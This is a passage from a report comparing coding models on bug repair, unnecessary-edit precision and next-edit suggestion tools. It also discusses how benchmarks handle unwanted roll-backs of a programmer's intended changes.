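| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 37.1% | 59.1% |

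Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had similar pass rates, but GPT-5.5's repairs contained many more unnecessary edits. A ranking by pass rate alone would put GPT-5.5 well ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, whose repairs were much more precise.

In a separate experiment on single-line bugs, every model's precision fell when the prompt did not ask for minimal edits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's was below 20%. Letting models try up to three times, with or without test results, raised pass rates and recall but not precision. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached only about 50% precision with access to the tests.

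All these repair scores come from models that were told there was something to repair. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) gives agents ordinary programming tasks, then applies tests from later real-world fixes to see whether they anticipated a defect that the task did not mention. When the agents received a description of the defect, they resolved 91.2% of cases on average, far more than without one. Popular add-on instructions for code review did not help them anticipate the defect. The defects were in the agents' own new code rather than a user's draft, but the result agrees with the explanations that Zhang and colleagues collected. A 95% repair rate like GPT-5.1's is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would detect a potential bug during completion.

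### Editors that change earlier lines

The closest current equivalent to the 2023 benchmarks is an editor that can suggest changes to code the user has already written. GitHub Next's *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions* describes a GitHub Copilot feature that does this using next-edit prediction. At first it worked only near the cursor. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, extended it to the whole file, so Copilot can in principle correct an operator several screens above the line being typed. A GitHub demonstration shows the feature fixing typos and syntax errors, which are easier to detect than the valid but wrong code in buggy-HumanEval.

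Published tests of such tools mostly measure how well they predict what a developer did next. Lu and colleagues check whether a suggestion matches the developer's edit and is in the right place. They do not run the code, because real projects have too many dependencies, so a correct repair that differs from the developer's gets no credit for working. Chen and colleagues, at Ant Group, test whether their tool moves to another location when and only when the developer did. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* includes a version of HumanEval with completion tasks inside existing code. This is closer to this report's subject, but it is meant to measure completion ability. The paper also sorts recorded editing sessions into sets named MustHave, NiceToHave and MustAvoid, and tracks how often a model suggests no edit.

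The 2026 tests penalize unwanted edits, which the 2023 benchmarks could detect only by running the remedies on correct prefixes. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) has one set of examples to test for suggestions that delete valid code and another, called Roll-back, to test for suggestions that wrongly undo a change the user has just made.

A test of repair can reward a model for rolling back an edit the programmer intended. If a programmer has just changed `balance += op` to `balance -= op` in `below_zero`, restoring the plus sign may repair a potential bug or undo a deliberate choice. The code can be the same in both cases, so the only way to tell is to look at the programmer's other edits or ask the programmer.
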